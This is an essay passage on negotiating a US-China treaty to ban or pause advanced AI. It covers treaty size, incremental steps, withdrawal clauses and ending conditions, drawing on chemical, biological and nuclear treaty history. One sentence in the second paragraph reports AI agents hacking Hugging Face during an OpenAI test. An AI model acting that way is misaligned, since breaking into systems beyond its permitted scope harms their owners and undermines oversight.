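Lewis writes that an agreement on AI requires a small number of parties who see the same danger and agree that they need to do something about it. In August 2026, before the Washington summit, he thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss the risks seriously with the United States.

The US and Chinese governments now seem closer to agreeing about the danger. During the summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, reports in *Statement* that a UN-backed scientific panel then warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Xi and Trump have both since talked about keeping people in control. But neither has said publicly that superintelligence might be uncontrollable, and if they think better engineering can fix the danger, they have no reason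 to stop developing it.

They have agreed to do very little about it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

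The talks between Trump and Xi have few participants. Lewis thinks the UN is the wrong place to start, because every additional government makes agreement harder, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to ask for seats. He also would not let company leaders take part as equals of governments. The chemical industry's role in the CWC fits this advice, because companies advised the negotiators and tested inspections but did not sign anything.

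Lewis's conditions fit the history of the two weapons treaties only loosely. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the BWC without a biological disaster to frighten them, because they thought they were giving up little or, in the Soviet case, were prepared to cheat. About 40 parties negotiated the CWC by consensus, and they still succeeded once the two main rivals had settled their differences. A strong shared fear seems to matter more when the sacrifice is large, as it would be with an AI ban.

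### Two governments or two hundred

The main argument for starting with the United States and China is that fewer governments would have to agree. If each government had an 80% chance of accepting a treaty and decided independently, the chance that all would accept would be 64% with two governments and about 11% with ten.

But the two governments that matter most also have the most to lose. If each had only a 30% chance of accepting, the chance that both would accept is 9%, slightly lower than the chance that all ten willing governments would. The Paris Call attracted signatories fairly easily among countries that don't lead the race.

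Lewis adds that China may negotiate to slow the United States down. He writes that in talks on conventional weapons, it carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators would be tempted to use the same tactic with a compute threshold. A country with fewer chips but efficient methods would want a low limit on training compute, while one with better hardware would want limits on research. Each could argue that its choice was safer. American officials could use the tactic too, and Chinese negotiators would be right to look for it.

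Two parties negotiating alone also have no one to propose a compromise when talks stall. In the CWC negotiations, Australia and Germany could offer compromises that neither Washington nor Moscow had to present as its own concession. Britain, Singapore or the UN secretary-general might do the same for AI, even without a vote on the limit.

Other countries would make demands before joining. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. Developing countries made comparable demands in the chemical weapons talks and won a clause on free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. An AI ban could offer them access to existing models, but it could not let every country build AI on its own terms.

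It would probably be better for the United States and China to settle the limit and the inspections first, with some outside help, and then bargain with other countries over access. This puts the hardest negotiation first. A large conference could produce a text sooner, but the United States and China could both ignore it.

### A full treaty or a series of steps

Governments reached the chemical ban in stages, without planning to, and nuclear diplomacy also began with small steps. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first limits on missiles in May 1972.

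Small steps carry little political risk and can build some trust. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, made this argument about farm trade, an easier subject on which the United States and China could show results before taking on AI and chips. In AI, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could serve the same purpose. Officials who had compared test results for two years would find it easier to negotiate a limit.

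This step-by-step approach is slow. If AI diplomacy moved at the pace of those nuclear talks, the first limits would come in 2035, nine years after the incident channel. By then, if the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling threefold a year, one H100 chip could take little more than a day to train the equivalent of a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations. Small steps can also reduce the political pressure for larger ones, because a president with a hotline in place can tell worried voters that he has acted.

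A complete treaty lets negotiators trade one concession for another. For example, a government might accept intrusive inspections in return for an end to export controls, but only if both are negotiated together. The CWC was negotiated this way, and it took 12 years of formal talks to produce a text. Many of the methods for checking an AI ban still need development, so a complete treaty signed next year would contain promises that nobody yet knows how to verify.

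Finke's proposal to impose limits first and settle their final terms later avoids some of this delay. The two governments could start with only a simple cap on training and a register of the largest data centres, and add everything else while the cap was in force. However, they would accept the most painful part before the most reassuring part. In September Guterres warned against pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That criticism would be fair if the cap began without inspectors in the main data centres.

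### How states leave

Most arms treaties let members withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered their supreme interests. The member itself decides whether this has happened.

| Treaty | Intended duration | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited | Three months | North Korea withdrew in 2003; many members don't accept that the withdrawal was valid |
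| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| BWC, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| CWC, 1993 | Unlimited | 90 days | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty expired in 2026 |

Governments have left treaties that kept them from weapons they wanted. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build missile defences, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted a bomb. Few governments have wanted chemical or biological weapons badly enough to leave the BWC or the CWC openly, and those that did want them could stay in and cheat. The good record of these two treaties is therefore weak evidence that an AI ban would last, because the ban would deny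 its members something that many of them want very much.

The four months' notice of withdrawal that Finke suggests is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements. A state that had kept its chips could start developing banned AI soon after the period ended. A treaty could make the period more useful by keeping inspectors and seals in place until it ends, although a government determined to leave might expel the inspectors anyway.

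Negotiators could leave out the exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually has no right to withdraw from a treaty without one, except by common consent or after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke would prefer to omit the clause if no outside country could catch up with the members, but he includes it because an outside country might. A great power would probably insist on an exit clause, and no court could stop it from leaving even if the treaty had none.

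A change of leader may endanger a treaty more than its wording does. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029. An understanding between two presidents needs no vote in the Senate, but the next president can drop it as easily as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. A ratified treaty is somewhat harder to leave, but Trump would have to send it to the Senate, and 67 senators would have to vote for it.

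### How a temporary ban would end

Many supporters of an AI ban want it to last only until researchers can control superintelligence. The drafters of the CWC never had to say when their ban should end, because nobody expects making nerve gas to become safe. Finke surveys eight cases, including the BWC, and finds no treaty that sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose, so the drafters of an AI ban would have to invent them.

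The conditions that are easiest to check are the least informative. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer to build. A long period without AI accidents is better evidence, though still weak, since the systems in use would be less capable than those the ban forbids. Someone who wanted to prolong the ban could also cause an accident on purpose. Finke thinks progress in safety research would be the most accurate guide. Governments might ask a council of experts to judge it, but they would disagree about whom to appoint and how much risk is acceptable.

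The rule for what happens when members disagree may matter more than the conditions. Under Finke's proposal, members that could not agree on conditions after five years could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A government that wanted to resume development could do so by rejecting every condition and refusing the extension. If the ban instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, any member could prolong it indefinitely, including one that was behind and wanted to hold the leader back. The United States and China would both want to know which rule applied before they signed, and each might change its mind about the rule if their positions in the race changed.

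Lifting a cap suddenly would also cause a jump in capability. Suppose developers could use 10²⁶ operations for one model when the ban began, their hardware doubled every year, and the cap was 10²⁴. Five years later they could use 3.2 × 10²⁷ operations, 3,200 times the cap. If governments then raised the cap tenfold each year while hardware kept doubling, the cap would take another five years to reach what developers could use. Raising the cap gradually is safer, but it gives members several more years to argue about each increase, and the most impatient members more reason to leave.

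The nearest precedent is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had not agreed on inspections or an end date. France, which was not part of the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, with almost no warning, and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built, so it had evidently prepared during the pause. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did. In 1963 the three governments banned most kinds of test, but not underground tests, because they could not agree on how to check for them.
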